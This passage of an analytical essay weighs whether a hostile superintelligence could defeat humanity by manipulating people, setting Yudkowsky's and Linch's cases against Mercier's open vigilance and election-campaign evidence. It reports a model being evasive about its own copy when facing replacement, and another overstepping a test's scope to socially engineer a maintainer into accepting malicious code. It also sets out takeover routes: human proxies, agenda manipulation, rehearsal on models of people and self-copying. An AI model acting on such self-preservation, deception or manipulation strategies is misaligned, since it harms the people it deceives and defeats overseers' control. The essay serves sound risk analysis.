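# Could a hostile superintelligence defeat humanity by manipulating people?

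## The argument, its premises and its terms

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, including dealing with people. Writers on AI risk have proposed several ways such a system could harm humanity if it set out to, including hacking, new weapons and control of the economy. Manipulation differs somewhat from these because the AI would need very few resources of its own to begin. People already control the money, laboratories, armies and passwords, and an AI that can get people to act can make some use of all of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, counts persuasive AI among the classic risk scenarios partly because an AI that cannot yet act in the world by itself might convince humans to act on its behalf.

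Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that a superintelligence could defeat humanity by manipulating people, while sceptics hold that people and societies are hard to influence, even for a very clever talker. The two sides often have different steps of the argument in mind, so it helps to list them.

1. An agent far more capable than people wants an outcome that would do them great harm.
2. Human minds and institutions have weaknesses that this agent could find.
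3. People cannot repair those weaknesses in time.
4. The agent has channels through which it can reach people.
5. The agent can turn influence over people into the power to do great harm.
6. People would not block the attempt, or slow it enough to defeat it.

Conclusion: the agent would probably succeed.

Even with "probably" rather than "certainly" in its conclusion, the argument needs premises that are quite likely to be true. If the first premise is granted, the other five are jointly more likely than not only if each has, on average, a probability of at least about 87 per cent given the ones before it, since 0.87 to the fifth power is almost exactly one half. At 80 per cent each, the joint probability is about a third. However, several of the premises are easier to satisfy than they look. The AI needs only some weakness, in some people, that it can exploit through some channel, and it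 can fail with most of the people it approaches. The premises also support one another, because an AI skilled enough to find weaknesses that everybody else had missed is probably also good at hiding what it does with them.

### What the argument assumes and what it can lose

The first premise assumes that the superintelligence is hostile, and whether one would be is a separate question. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the case in the philosopher's book *Superintelligence* (2014), also treats a superintelligence's power and its goals separately. One of its theses is that a superintelligence would have the means to control any resource on earth, including humans. Another is that a system's cognitive abilities do not determine its final goals. A reader can accept either thesis and reject the other.

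An AI could be far ahead of people in general ability but only somewhat better at influencing them, if there is a limit to how much anyone can influence another person by communicating. Assuming that an AI is far more capable than people therefore does not establish that it is far better at manipulating them. Defining superintelligence as the power to talk anybody into anything assumes what the argument needs to show, and a sceptic has no reason to accept that definition.

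The remaining premises can fail separately, and each failure would weaken the argument differently. If human minds and institutions had no weaknesses for the AI to find, it could still offer people good advice and fair bargains, but it would have no general way of getting them to act against their own interests. If the weaknesses exist but people can repair them in time, the AI would have some early successes, as fraudsters do before banks change their procedures, but its advantage would shrink as people learned. If the AI had no channels for reaching people, it could not manipulate them, even if everything the argument claims about minds were true.

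The conclusion depends most on the step from influence to power. Without that step, an AI might still win devoted followers, sway elections and empty bank accounts, but this would not show that it could achieve a takeover, meaning power that humans can no longer take back. The argument would be even further from establishing extinction, which a takeover may or may not lead to. The AI would have to work through human proxies, people who act for it, knowingly or not, and supply it with physical labour, money, positions of authority or legal standing. How much they could do for it depends on armies, laboratories and supply chains as much as on human psychology. If people would notice the attempt and resist, the argument shows only that a hostile AI could do damage until somebody stopped it, and the amount of damage would depend on how long that took.

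### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Persuasion, in the broad sense the argument needs, means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, uses the term about as broadly, as shifting people's beliefs, preferences, emotions, attention or identity to get them to do what one wants, and explicitly includes deception. Narrower terms distinguish the means, such as the different ways a man might get a receptionist to let him into a records room.

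Suppose a man wants a clerk to let him into a records room. If he shows her a letter of authority and the rule that admits auditors, both of which she can check, he is using rational persuasion. If he falsely says that he is an auditor, he is using deception, which means leading someone to believe what one knows to be false. He could also say nothing untrue, but arrive at five to six on a Friday, knowing that she has a child to collect, and keep asking until opening the door is the quickest way for her to leave. The lie and the Friday visit are both manipulation, which is influence that works by deceiving people or getting round their judgement rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. Threatening her with violence is coercion, because her judgement still works but he has made refusing too dangerous. Social engineering, a term from computer security, means tricking or pressing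 a person into giving access, information or approval that they should withhold. The lie and the Friday visit are also social engineering if he has no business in the records room.

The Friday visit is hard to classify, because the receptionist may know quite well that the man is wearing her down. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion, by contrast, uses honest and rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) similarly defines online manipulation as the covert use of information technology to influence decisions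 by exploiting weaknesses in how people make them. By these definitions, the Friday visit may be pressure rather than manipulation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, complains that people easily conflate persuasion, which gives reasons that a listener can inspect and reject, with manipulation, which deceives. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* does this when it illustrates how manipulation could be good with the example of persuading people to eat better, which a doctor does by giving reasons.

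A hostile AI could also do a good deal of harm through persuasion that seems legitimate. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch 2026), a second article for Forethought, covers claims that are true but misleading. It also covers a subtler case, modelled by economists, in which the persuader chooses which true facts come to light. Suppose that a board will approve a chemical plant only if it thinks the plant is at least 50 per cent likely to be safe, and that it initially puts the chance at 20 per cent. An adviser who wants approval chooses the safety test. A perfect test would win approval 20 per cent of the time. The adviser instead picks a test that passes every safe plant and a quarter of the unsafe ones. This test gives a pass 40 per cent of the time (20 per cent from safe plants, and a quarter of 80 per cent from unsafe ones), and a plant that passes is exactly 50 per cent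 likely to be safe, which is just enough for approval. The adviser has doubled the chance of approval without lying, and this works even if the board knows exactly how the test was designed. The board could protect itself by commissioning its own test, but that is harder if it has come to rely on this adviser than if it has several.

Linch's list also includes changing what people expect of one another, for instance by convincing each general that all the others support a coup, which may then become true. It leaves out crude coercion, such as a robot pointing a gun, and crude payment. The exclusion is sensible, because such a threat depends on having a gun and takes little skill with people. Skilful blackmail is harder to classify, because finding the secret and judging how the victim will react are social skills.

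Superhuman persuasion means persuasive ability meaningfully above that of the most persuasive humans on several important dimensions. Linch places it above a scale that runs from the median person, through the median professional at their own job, to the human peak, such as Bill Clinton in political conversation or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy. It does not require being able to convince anyone of anything, or finding a cognitive exploit, which is a hypothetical input that makes a mind malfunction in a chosen way, as a software exploit does to a program. The premise about human weaknesses can therefore be met by ordinary ones such as vanity, loneliness, greed, haste and misplaced trust, which confidence tricksters have exploited for centuries. It is uncertain how much more effectively an AI could exploit them.

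### From the boxed adviser to the forecast of superhuman persuasion

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge made an early version of this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them and examining what they produced. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free".

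The masters listen because they want the prisoner's advice, and this gives the prisoner a way to escape. But speed helps the prisoner less than Vinge allowed. If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than the masters, ten years for the prisoner are a little over five minutes for them, long enough to read a few pages but not to carry out a plan. The prisoner has ample time to prepare each message, but the masters still reply at their own pace, so it gets few chances to learn what works on them. Vinge regarded speed as the weak form of superhumanity and thought that a mind of a better kind, about which he could say little, would matter more. He also expected that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less able, so competition would favour less restricted machines, which bears on whether people would block an AI that was making them money.

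Researchers later called the confined adviser an Oracle AI, which *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The design is appealing because it seems to keep the benefits of a powerful AI while preventing it from acting directly. But people ask questions in order to act on the answers, so an Oracle that cared about the outcome could choose its answers to bring about the one it preferred. The paper reviews methods of control and finds considerable challenges even for such a narrow design.

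In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom included social manipulation among six "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI seeking control of the world. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* lists them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, gain support and encourage people to act as it wants. The guide adds that an AI without social skill might develop it if it were good enough at AI research. Bostrom's AI could therefore use the other five powers where manipulation failed. Anyone who argues from manipulation alone has to show that influence over people would be enough, or at least that it would get the AI everything else it needed.

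In October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before its general intelligence overtook that of humans (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). If persuasion comes first, people will face it before they have a superintelligence of their own to help them resist it. In a 2025 podcast interview, Altman was more worried about AI that persuades people by accident than about an intentional takeover (Conversations with Tyler, 2025, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*). Accidental persuasion is a different danger from the one in the argument because it needs no hostile goal.

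Part of the forecast has already come true. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was reliably more persuasive than expert humans in conversation. Tadepalli replies that such results have not carried over outside the studies. Linch, who worries about superhuman persuasion, has become less sure of the order Altman predicted, and wrote in December 2026 that such persuasion now seemed somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research.

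### The channels open in late 2026

Unlike Vinge's prisoner, who could reach only a few masters, present AI systems reach a large part of humanity, mostly because people seek them out. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million, up from 200 million a year earlier. Tens of millions of people also use companion apps, whose whole purpose is a continuing relationship with an AI. People also meet AI-generated text in customer service and on social media, often without looking for it.

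People can be influenced without receiving anything that looks like a message. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about social media for five minutes with suggestions from a biased AI. Their beliefs moved by 13 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and fewer than 30 per cent detected the bias.

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account, can approach people who never chose to talk to an AI. They can research a person, buy things and deal with third parties, and Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent could send its target presents or blackmail them. One of their examples is a fraudulent email inviting an expert to join a research project. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote it from a profile of the expert that an AI had compiled. AI can also clone voices, and in one study they cite, listeners mistook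 the clones for the real speaker in 80 per cent of cases. AI-generated material that combines video, sound and text seems easier to detect than sound or text alone, but people do badly with video too. In another study, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that participants identified from 10.7 to 21.6 per cent.

Even if its makers kept an AI off the internet, it could still talk to them. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a test in which researchers told another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 3, to defend its goal at all costs, then let it read messages suggesting they would replace it. When a supposed manager asked how a copy of the model had ended up on another server, the model reasoned that it should be vague and answered that it wasn't sure how that had happened. Because of the instruction, the test is poor evidence of what a model would do unprompted, but it does show that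 an AI can reach the people who decide whether it keeps running through an ordinary work conversation.

It is easier to get access to people than to get their attention. Bengio and colleagues note that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and that people who hear several competing views may be less moved by any one. Many of the channels for reaching people also run through companies that can read the messages and block them. A chatbot that someone consults every day faces fewer of these obstacles than an email from a stranger, because the user is already listening and may not ask anyone else.

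## The case that a superintelligence could manipulate people and win

People who expect a superintelligence to win by manipulation disagree about how strange its methods would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, think it could use methods that no human has imagined. Linch expects it to do roughly what gifted politicians and diplomats already do, only better. Yudkowsky and Soares's view, if true, would largely settle the question, but it relies on weaknesses in the human mind that nobody has yet found. Linch's view assumes much less about the mind, so it requires a fuller explanation of how influence would lead to victory.

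### The brain as an insecure system

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the strong version in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They regard the brain as an insecure system. Evolution shaped it partly to deal with other people, and never tested it against an adversary far cleverer than any of them. Nobody has tried most of the sights, sounds and sentences that a brain could take in, so nobody knows what they would do. People also cannot foresee a method that rests on knowledge they lack. A general in 1800 could search his tent for spies, but he would not have thought to look for a microphone. Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess, quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, is that a superintelligence would attack with "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible".

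In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky lists kinds of AI that people would have to get right on the first attempt because nobody would survive a failure to try again. One is an AI "smart enough to treat humans as manipulable machinery" that has any two-way contact with them, authorised or not. He thinks that for an AI much smarter than humans, "being able to produce outputs that humans look at" is probably enough to escape human control, especially if its makers trained it on terabytes of internet text. According to The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, Yudkowsky ran role-plays in 2002 in which at least two human gatekeepers let out a person playing a confined AI, but the players kept their conversations secret.

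Sceptics often ask what the AI would say, and Yudkowsky answers that nobody could know. His *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), an entry in the online reference work Arbital, calls an agent uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well by making those moves. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book similarly argues that we can be sure the chess program Stockfish will beat any human without knowing how. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story of a takeover in the book, but they write in *Resources for Part II*, from its online supplement, that the story isn't a prediction. Each added detail makes a particular story less likely, but many different stories may end the same way.

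This is a fair answer to anyone who demands the exact words, but it does not show that such words exist. We trust Stockfish because it has a long record of winning a game whose rules we know. Even Stockfish would lose if it started with only a king against a competent player with all sixteen pieces, so superior play does not make up for every disadvantage. Yudkowsky's own example also suggests a limit, since a novice who cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the chessboard still knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. The strong version of the argument therefore depends on there being powerful ways to influence people that remain undiscovered. An AI could also surprise people and still fail, because Yudkowsky allows in the same Arbital entry that an AI might be unpredictable merely because it searches where people have difficulty looking, while being less competent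 than they are.

The Argument's review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* faults the book for leaving several assumptions undefended, but finds it strongest on the claim that a superintelligence could probably kill us. That claim covers far more than manipulation. In Yudkowsky's usual example, the AI bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to do a small laboratory job, then uses its mastery of nanotechnology to do the rest. Finding such a helper is closer to hiring a contractor than to exploiting hidden weaknesses in the brain. If nanotechnology is as easy for a superintelligence as Yudkowsky supposes, it hardly matters whether the brain has such weaknesses. They matter more if the technology is hard, because the AI would then need many people to work for it for a long time.

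### How far the comparison with software holds

Schneier's *The Coming AI Hackers* defines a vulnerability in computer security as a bug that an attacker can deliberately trigger to create a condition they can use. Software is full of bugs but works well most of the time, because ordinary use rarely triggers them. In Schneier's example, Chinese military hackers got into the credit agency Equifax through a flaw in the software behind a web page for consumer complaints. They then moved through the network, collected usernames and passwords, and downloaded personal information on about 147 million people.

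Some of this applies to people. A person who copes well with ordinary life may still fail when given an input chosen to make them fail, and optical illusions show that some such inputs work on nearly everyone. One careless employee can also expose a whole organisation, which resembles the Equifax break-in. However, an illusion only makes people misjudge a length or a colour. It takes experiments to find out whether any input can bypass people's judgement and make them take an action the attacker has chosen.

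With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10 to the power of 400 possible strings of a hundred words. People have read almost none of them, but almost all of them are gibberish that a reader would ignore. The strong version therefore needs more than a large number of untried inputs. It needs some reason to think that dangerous strings exist among the rest and that an AI could find them. People have also presumably been deceiving one another over food, mates and status for as long as they have been able to talk, and anyone who believed every lie would have done badly. Evolution should therefore have given us some defence against human tricks, though perhaps not against tricks that no human could play.

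Minds are also harder to attack than programs in several ways. Every copy of a program has the same flaws, so an attack that works on one works on all of them, whereas people differ in what they want, fear and know. A hacker can install a copy of the program at home and attack it a million times without anybody finding out. Nobody can do this with a person, who remembers the failed attempts and may tell a friend about them. People also become wary when they sense manipulation. A hijacked program runs whatever code the attacker puts into it, but a clerk who has agreed to open the records room still has her own aims and may change her mind before she does it.

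An AI that talks to hundreds of millions of people could partly overcome this by varying its wording slightly between users and recording the results, without any user noticing anything odd. It would learn a good deal about small effects on ordinary decisions, but much less about how to get a general to join a coup, because it cannot quietly try that on a thousand generals. In one respect, people are more vulnerable than the comparison with machines suggests. Engineers can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every machine overnight, but they can't do that for minds, and each generation has to learn about swindlers afresh.

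An AI can also attack people and machines together. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes an incident from the institute's own testing in the summer of 2026. A model tried to solve a technical cybersecurity challenge by going outside the permitted scope and using social engineering to push the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

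### An AI somewhat better than the best humans

In the modest version of the case, Linch argues that AI persuasion is already well within the human range, can go significantly beyond the human peak, and is reasonably likely to do so in the near future. Linch considers superhuman manipulation a key capability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to takeover. It could also be catastrophic without a takeover, for instance by giving people false beliefs just when they have to manage the arrival of superhuman AI, or by locking in preferences they would have dropped on reflection. Linch concludes that people should do much more to counter it, and thinks many in AI safety wrongly treat persuasion as one of many things to monitor.

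Linch adds two more examples to Clinton and Zhou: Sam Altman, as a corporate politician, and Muhammad, as the founder of a religious movement. He imagines an AI clearly better than each of them at his own speciality. Such an AI could concentrate on a few people who control something important, such as a company, a ministry or an army. It could also back several ambitious human proxies at once, drop the ones who made no progress, and wait for a crisis in which the others had a chance. People have seized countries without any cognitive exploits, so the modest version requires nothing obviously impossible.

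Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also relies on such methods. According to The Spectator, they think a new superintelligence would probably need humans to allow it to work at first. In their story, an AI called Sable starts cults, funds organised crime and gets the money for a laboratory from a man it has manipulated through gambling wins. They also point to a real language model, Truth Terminal, which had an account on X and asked its audience for money to hire a server. AI Frontiers reports that it came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency through donations. Truth Terminal simply asked for money, so this is better evidence that people will give money to a machine than that a machine can deceive them.

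However, the achievements of Linch's famous persuaders are a poor measure of what their skill alone could do. Zhou negotiated with the backing of a large state. Clinton had a party and could meet voters in person, and he still lost a race for Congress in 1974 and the governorship of Arkansas in 1980. We also forget the equally gifted people who failed because they tried at the wrong moment. An AI somewhat better than Clinton at talking might therefore do no better than Clinton would have done without a party, at least until it found people to form one.

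Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. He compares the persuader to a dealer on a stock exchange, who lets people buy and sell when they want to and takes a small cut. A very intelligent AI could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both the other person and itself. Binder treats this honest kind of persuasion as a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, and expects even that bound to be well above human ability once models are intelligent enough.

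Fair deals could help an AI that wants to harm people, because a deal can be good for both parties and bad for everybody else. A company might profit from giving an AI more control over its factories, and a minister might do better work by relying on its advice, while each decision slightly increased the danger to everyone. The AI could tell the truth about what each of them stood to gain. This method fails with people who see the wider danger and care about it, so the AI would have to go beyond honest persuasion with them.

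There is also some reason to expect AIs to become more persuasive even if nobody aims for it. Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), argues that each improvement in language and reasoning also makes an AI better at understanding and influencing people. Developers can also train for persuasiveness directly. In *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*, jsteinhardt notes that such training makes models more persuasive, and rightly takes this as a sign that those models had room to improve. It does not show how much room, and to estimate that we need some account of what an AI could do that Clinton could not.

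### Combining the great persuaders

One proposal is that an AI could combine the strengths of many persuaders. Perhaps no single salesman, preacher or politician can win over most people, but most people would fall for at least one of them. An AI that could play any of these roles, and could choose the right one for each person, would succeed far more often than any single human, even if it used only methods that humans have used before.

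Whether this works depends on how much the persuaders' audiences overlap. Suppose three persuaders can each win over 20 per cent of people. If they all appeal to the same 20 per cent, an AI that combines them wins over no more than that. If their audiences are statistically independent, about 51 per cent of people (0.8 cubed) would resist all three, so the AI wins over the other 49 per cent. If the audiences do not overlap at all, it wins over 60 per cent. The argument is therefore strongest if people have very different weak points, which would also make a universal cognitive exploit unlikely.

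The AI would also have to choose the right role early, because someone who has just turned away a flatterer will be suspicious of the stern moralist who turns up next. Some strengths do not combine well, or do not come from talk. A cult leader's influence may depend on keeping followers away from their families, and a statesman's on thirty years of keeping his word. Combining strengths is easier in private than in public, where people can compare what the AI has told each of them. AI's current advantage seems simpler. Hackenburg and colleagues traced it to supplying more information faster, and found that coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length.

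### Exploiting inconsistent preferences

People's preferences are not fully consistent, and decision theorists have long used the "money pump" to show how someone could exploit this. Suppose a tenant is choosing between three flats. Flat A is small and ten minutes from her work, B is a little larger and twenty minutes away, and C is larger again and thirty minutes away. She ignores a ten-minute difference, so she prefers B to A and C to B, but she notices a twenty-minute difference, so she prefers A to C. She lives in A, and a letting agent offers her a move to B for a £100 fee, then to C for another £100, then back to A for another £100. She agrees each time because she prefers the new flat, and she ends up back in A with £300 less.

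Real tenants would probably notice by the second round, if not before. The pump also takes a tenant's money only a little at a time, and it gives the agent no control over anything else she does. Being inconsistent about flats does not make her willing to betray her employer. But the example shows that the order in which someone hears the options can determine what she chooses, even if everything she hears is true. An assistant that selects and orders the options for millions of people has this kind of influence all the time.

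Groups can be inconsistent even when their members are not, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose three directors have to decide whether to expand a firm, sell it or wait. They rank the options from best to worst as follows.

| Director | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Expand | Sell | Wait |
| Brown | Sell | Wait | Expand |
| Clark | Wait | Expand | Sell |

Suppose two of a board's three members prefer expanding to selling, two prefer selling to waiting, and two prefer waiting to expanding. If the board votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the agenda can choose the result. If the first vote is between selling and waiting, selling wins and then loses to expanding. Starting with expanding against waiting leads to a sale, and starting with expanding against selling leads to a delay. An AI that drafted the board's agenda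 could do this without lying or changing anyone's mind.

However, the AI could not get every outcome it might want. A plan that all three directors rank last loses every vote, whatever the order. The directors can also insist on a different agenda, or vote tactically once they see where the order is leading. So an AI could achieve a lot by exploiting inconsistent preferences when people are torn between options, but it would need something else to make them accept an outcome they all dislike.

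### Rehearsing on a model of the person

A human negotiator may spend an evening imagining how the other side will react. An AI with a good model of a person could test thousands of approaches on the model and use only the best one on the person. The target would not see the failed attempts, which would remove one obstacle to treating minds like software.

A superintelligence might not need much information to build such a model. In *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's Yudkowsky notes that each bit of information can eliminate at most half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses, and that this limit leaves room for learning much faster than people do. If an AI began with a million equally likely descriptions of someone, twenty yes-or-no answers could in principle identify the right one, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. It would learn less from real answers, because people are evasive,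 change their minds and do not always know the truth about themselves. But many people have left years of messages and posts online, which contain far more information than twenty answers.

Yudkowsky also cites AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Persuasion is harder to practise this way. Go has exact rules, so a program can play real games against itself and determine who won. An AI that practises persuasion on an imagined person learns what works on its own idea of that person, which may not work on the real one.

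Errors in the AI's model of people matter more the more approaches it compares. Suppose that a thousand approaches each have a 5 per cent chance of working, but that the AI's estimates vary widely because its model is poor. The approach it ranks highest will look excellent, mostly because the model overrates it, but will still have only a 5 per cent chance of working. To improve the model, the AI has to see how real people respond. It can find out within minutes whether someone makes a donation or a purchase, but it has to wait five years to see whether a five-year plan to win someone's loyalty works.

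There may also be limits that no amount of data removes. *The Power of Intelligence*, an investigation of what unlimited intelligence could achieve, argues that some skills have ceilings, including predicting the behaviour of the human brain. In weather forecasting, tiny measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless. If brains are like this, even a superintelligence could not predict exactly what someone would say next month.

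A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replies that exact prediction is often unnecessary. A good pinball player keeps the ball in the parts of the table where it stays under control, without calculating its whole path. Similarly, a manipulator can steer people into situations where almost everybody does the same thing. It is easy to predict that a tired official will sign the form he signs every Friday, even if it is hard to predict what he will think about that afternoon. This seems to me the more important point for an AI with time to prepare, because it can arrange the situation as well as choose the words. But it helps most with routine behaviour. Handing over an army is not a routine decision, and the people who could make it tend to have more alert advisers around them.

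### Copies, memory and patience

An AI could also copy itself and have the copies persuade many people at the same time. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares think even an AI like a "moderately genius human" would outcompete us, partly because it could copy itself almost instantly, while a human takes about twenty years to grow up. The copies could pursue the same goal and work around the clock. According to The Spectator, their book also claims that a machine could do a thousand years of human thinking in a month. At that speed, about 12,000 times ours, the AI, like Vinge's prisoner, would have ample time to prepare each message.

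Copies would be especially useful for deceptions that need accomplices. Human swindlers have to find people who can keep a secret, pay them, and hope that none of them talks to the police. An AI could play the investor, the lawyer and the satisfied customer itself, remember exactly what each had said, and keep up the deception for years. But copies are likely to share habits and blind spots, so investigators who learned to recognise one might recognise them all.

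How far persistence can make up for a low success rate depends on the risk of exposure. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of working, attempts are independent and failure has no consequences, a hundred attempts give about an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. But if each attempt also has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the AI and ending the campaign, and the AI keeps trying until it succeeds or is exposed, its chance of succeeding first is 2/(2+1), or two thirds. With a 5 per cent chance of exposure per attempt, that falls to 2/(2+5), or about 29 per cent. Extra copies would bring the result sooner, but they would not improve these odds unless they also made the AI more persuasive or harder to catch.

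## The case that people and societies are hard to manipulate

Being able to copy itself, wait patiently and model each person well would help an AI much less if people rarely let anyone talk them into harming themselves. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks they rarely do. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are much less gullible than their reputation suggests, and that they go wrong more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information.

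### Open vigilance

Mercier begins with an evolutionary argument that communication can last only if both the sender and the receiver gain from it on average. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he credits the basic idea to the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague. If messages usually harmed their receivers, the receivers would evolve to ignore them, much as cave animals may lose their sight. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to show them where something is. Humans rely on one another's information for nearly everything, and Mercier thinks they can do so safely only because they check it.

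Mercier calls these checks open vigilance. People first compare what they hear with what they already believe, so a man who is told that an elephant is in his garden will probably doubt it. He may still accept the news if he gets a good argument or trusts the speaker. Trust depends on whether the speaker is likely to know the truth and likely to tell it. A brother may be well informed and loyal, but his siblings shouldn't believe him when he advises them to fold in a poker game against him. When a message fails these checks, people mostly keep the belief they had. Mercier says that they do this even when they are tired or distracted, and that attempts to brainwash prisoners in the Korean War produced no real converts.

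Open vigilance protects beliefs better than it protects actions. A receptionist may know that a man has no business in the records room and still let him in so that she can go home. But an AI that changes what people believe may not change what they do. Mercier distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide behaviour, from reflective beliefs, which people may hold sincerely but seldom act on. People who think an all-powerful CIA carried out the 11 September attacks, for example, usually say so openly, with no sign of fear that the CIA will kill them for it.

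Proponents reply that vigilance evolved against human speakers and relies on cues that an AI can easily supply. Mercier himself once gave 20 euros to a well-dressed stranger who said he was a doctor, was late for an urgent appointment, and had left his wallet at home. According to Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we’ve been misinformed about misinformation*, the man gave him a business card, but nobody answered the number on it.

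The psychologist Stanley Milgram showed how strongly such cues can influence people. In his experiments, a scientist at Yale urged volunteers to give a stranger what looked like severe electric shocks. About a quarter of the volunteers who had no doubts about the set-up went to the highest voltage. Mercier stresses that the scientist had to reason with them at length, and that Yale's prestige helped. But an AI could also reason with people and borrow somebody's prestige, and for many purposes persuading a quarter of them would be enough.

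People may also check what an AI says less carefully than what a person says. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to another participant and the rest that they were talking to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. Few people care much about when they exercise, so the effect may be smaller on questions that matter to them.

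*Risks from AI persuasion* accepts the evolutionary argument, but only for short interactions with people one has no reason to trust. Friends and partners probably have far more influence. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* similarly rejects the comparison of AI to a salesman, because users will have excellent reasons to believe an AI that serves them well. Mercier's theory allows for this, since a competent adviser with a good record deserves more trust. But users cannot check an AI's motives by its record, because a loyal AI and a hostile one that is waiting for its moment might give the same good advice for years.

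A reviewer on the site Traditions of Conflict agrees with Mercier that people are discriminating, but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, a summary of Mercier's book, attributes belief in quack medicine and wild rumours to bugs in mechanisms that otherwise work well. A hostile AI might only need to exploit those bugs. Open vigilance is a good argument against the claim that an AI could talk everybody into anything. It also weakens the modest version, because it reduces the number of people whom a better talker could win over, and Mercier expects AI persuasion to level off not very far above the most persuasive humans. It is a weaker argument against a cognitive exploit, which would by definition bypass people's checks.

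### What election campaigns achieve

Election campaigns give some idea of what well-funded professional persuaders can do. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new studies. In a typical field experiment, a campaign contacts a randomly chosen group of voters, and researchers compare how they vote, or say they will vote, with a group it did not contact. The existing experiments covered letters, phone calls, doorstep visits, television and online advertising. In the last two months before a general election, the average effect was 0.13 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that contact persuades about one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate is one in 175.

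For the new studies, Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, an organisation that sends out door-to-door canvassers. In most of the studies, voters first filled in a long survey on many subjects, so that they would not connect it with the visit. Canvassers then gave some voters a political message and others a placebo message. Both scripts opened the same way, so the researchers could compare only people who had come to the door. Follow-up surveys again showed an average effect of about zero close to the election. When Kalla and Broockman pooled these results with earlier studies of visits and phone calls, the average effect was 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

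The canvassers had the skill to persuade voters. In a primary election for mayor of Philadelphia, where all the candidates belonged to the same party, they raised support for their candidate by about 11 points. Kalla and Broockman think that in a general election most voters decide by party label and have already heard both sides' arguments. Campaigns can do better if they start early, but the effect fades. Around the end of August 2016, a visit from a canvasser raised support for the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio by about six points, but the gain had disappeared by election day.

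An AI could avoid some of these difficulties. Working America used its early experiments to find the kinds of voters who responded, then concentrated on them. In a summary of their findings, Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this won 5.6 more votes in the presidential race per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. They warn that the evidence for such exceptions is weaker and that some may be flukes. But an AI that talked to millions of people could run experiments like these constantly.

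Fading also matters less outside elections. A voter persuaded in August may change his mind back before November, but a clerk persuaded to send money cannot get it back by changing his mind. Kalla and Broockman's results are strong evidence against the modest version where it depends on winning over the public on questions where people have already taken sides. They are much weaker evidence about privately persuading a minister on a technical decision that nobody else is discussing, because there may be no party label and no opponent. All these campaigns used familiar methods, so they did not test the undiscovered ones that the strong version relies on.

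### How much room is left above the best persuaders

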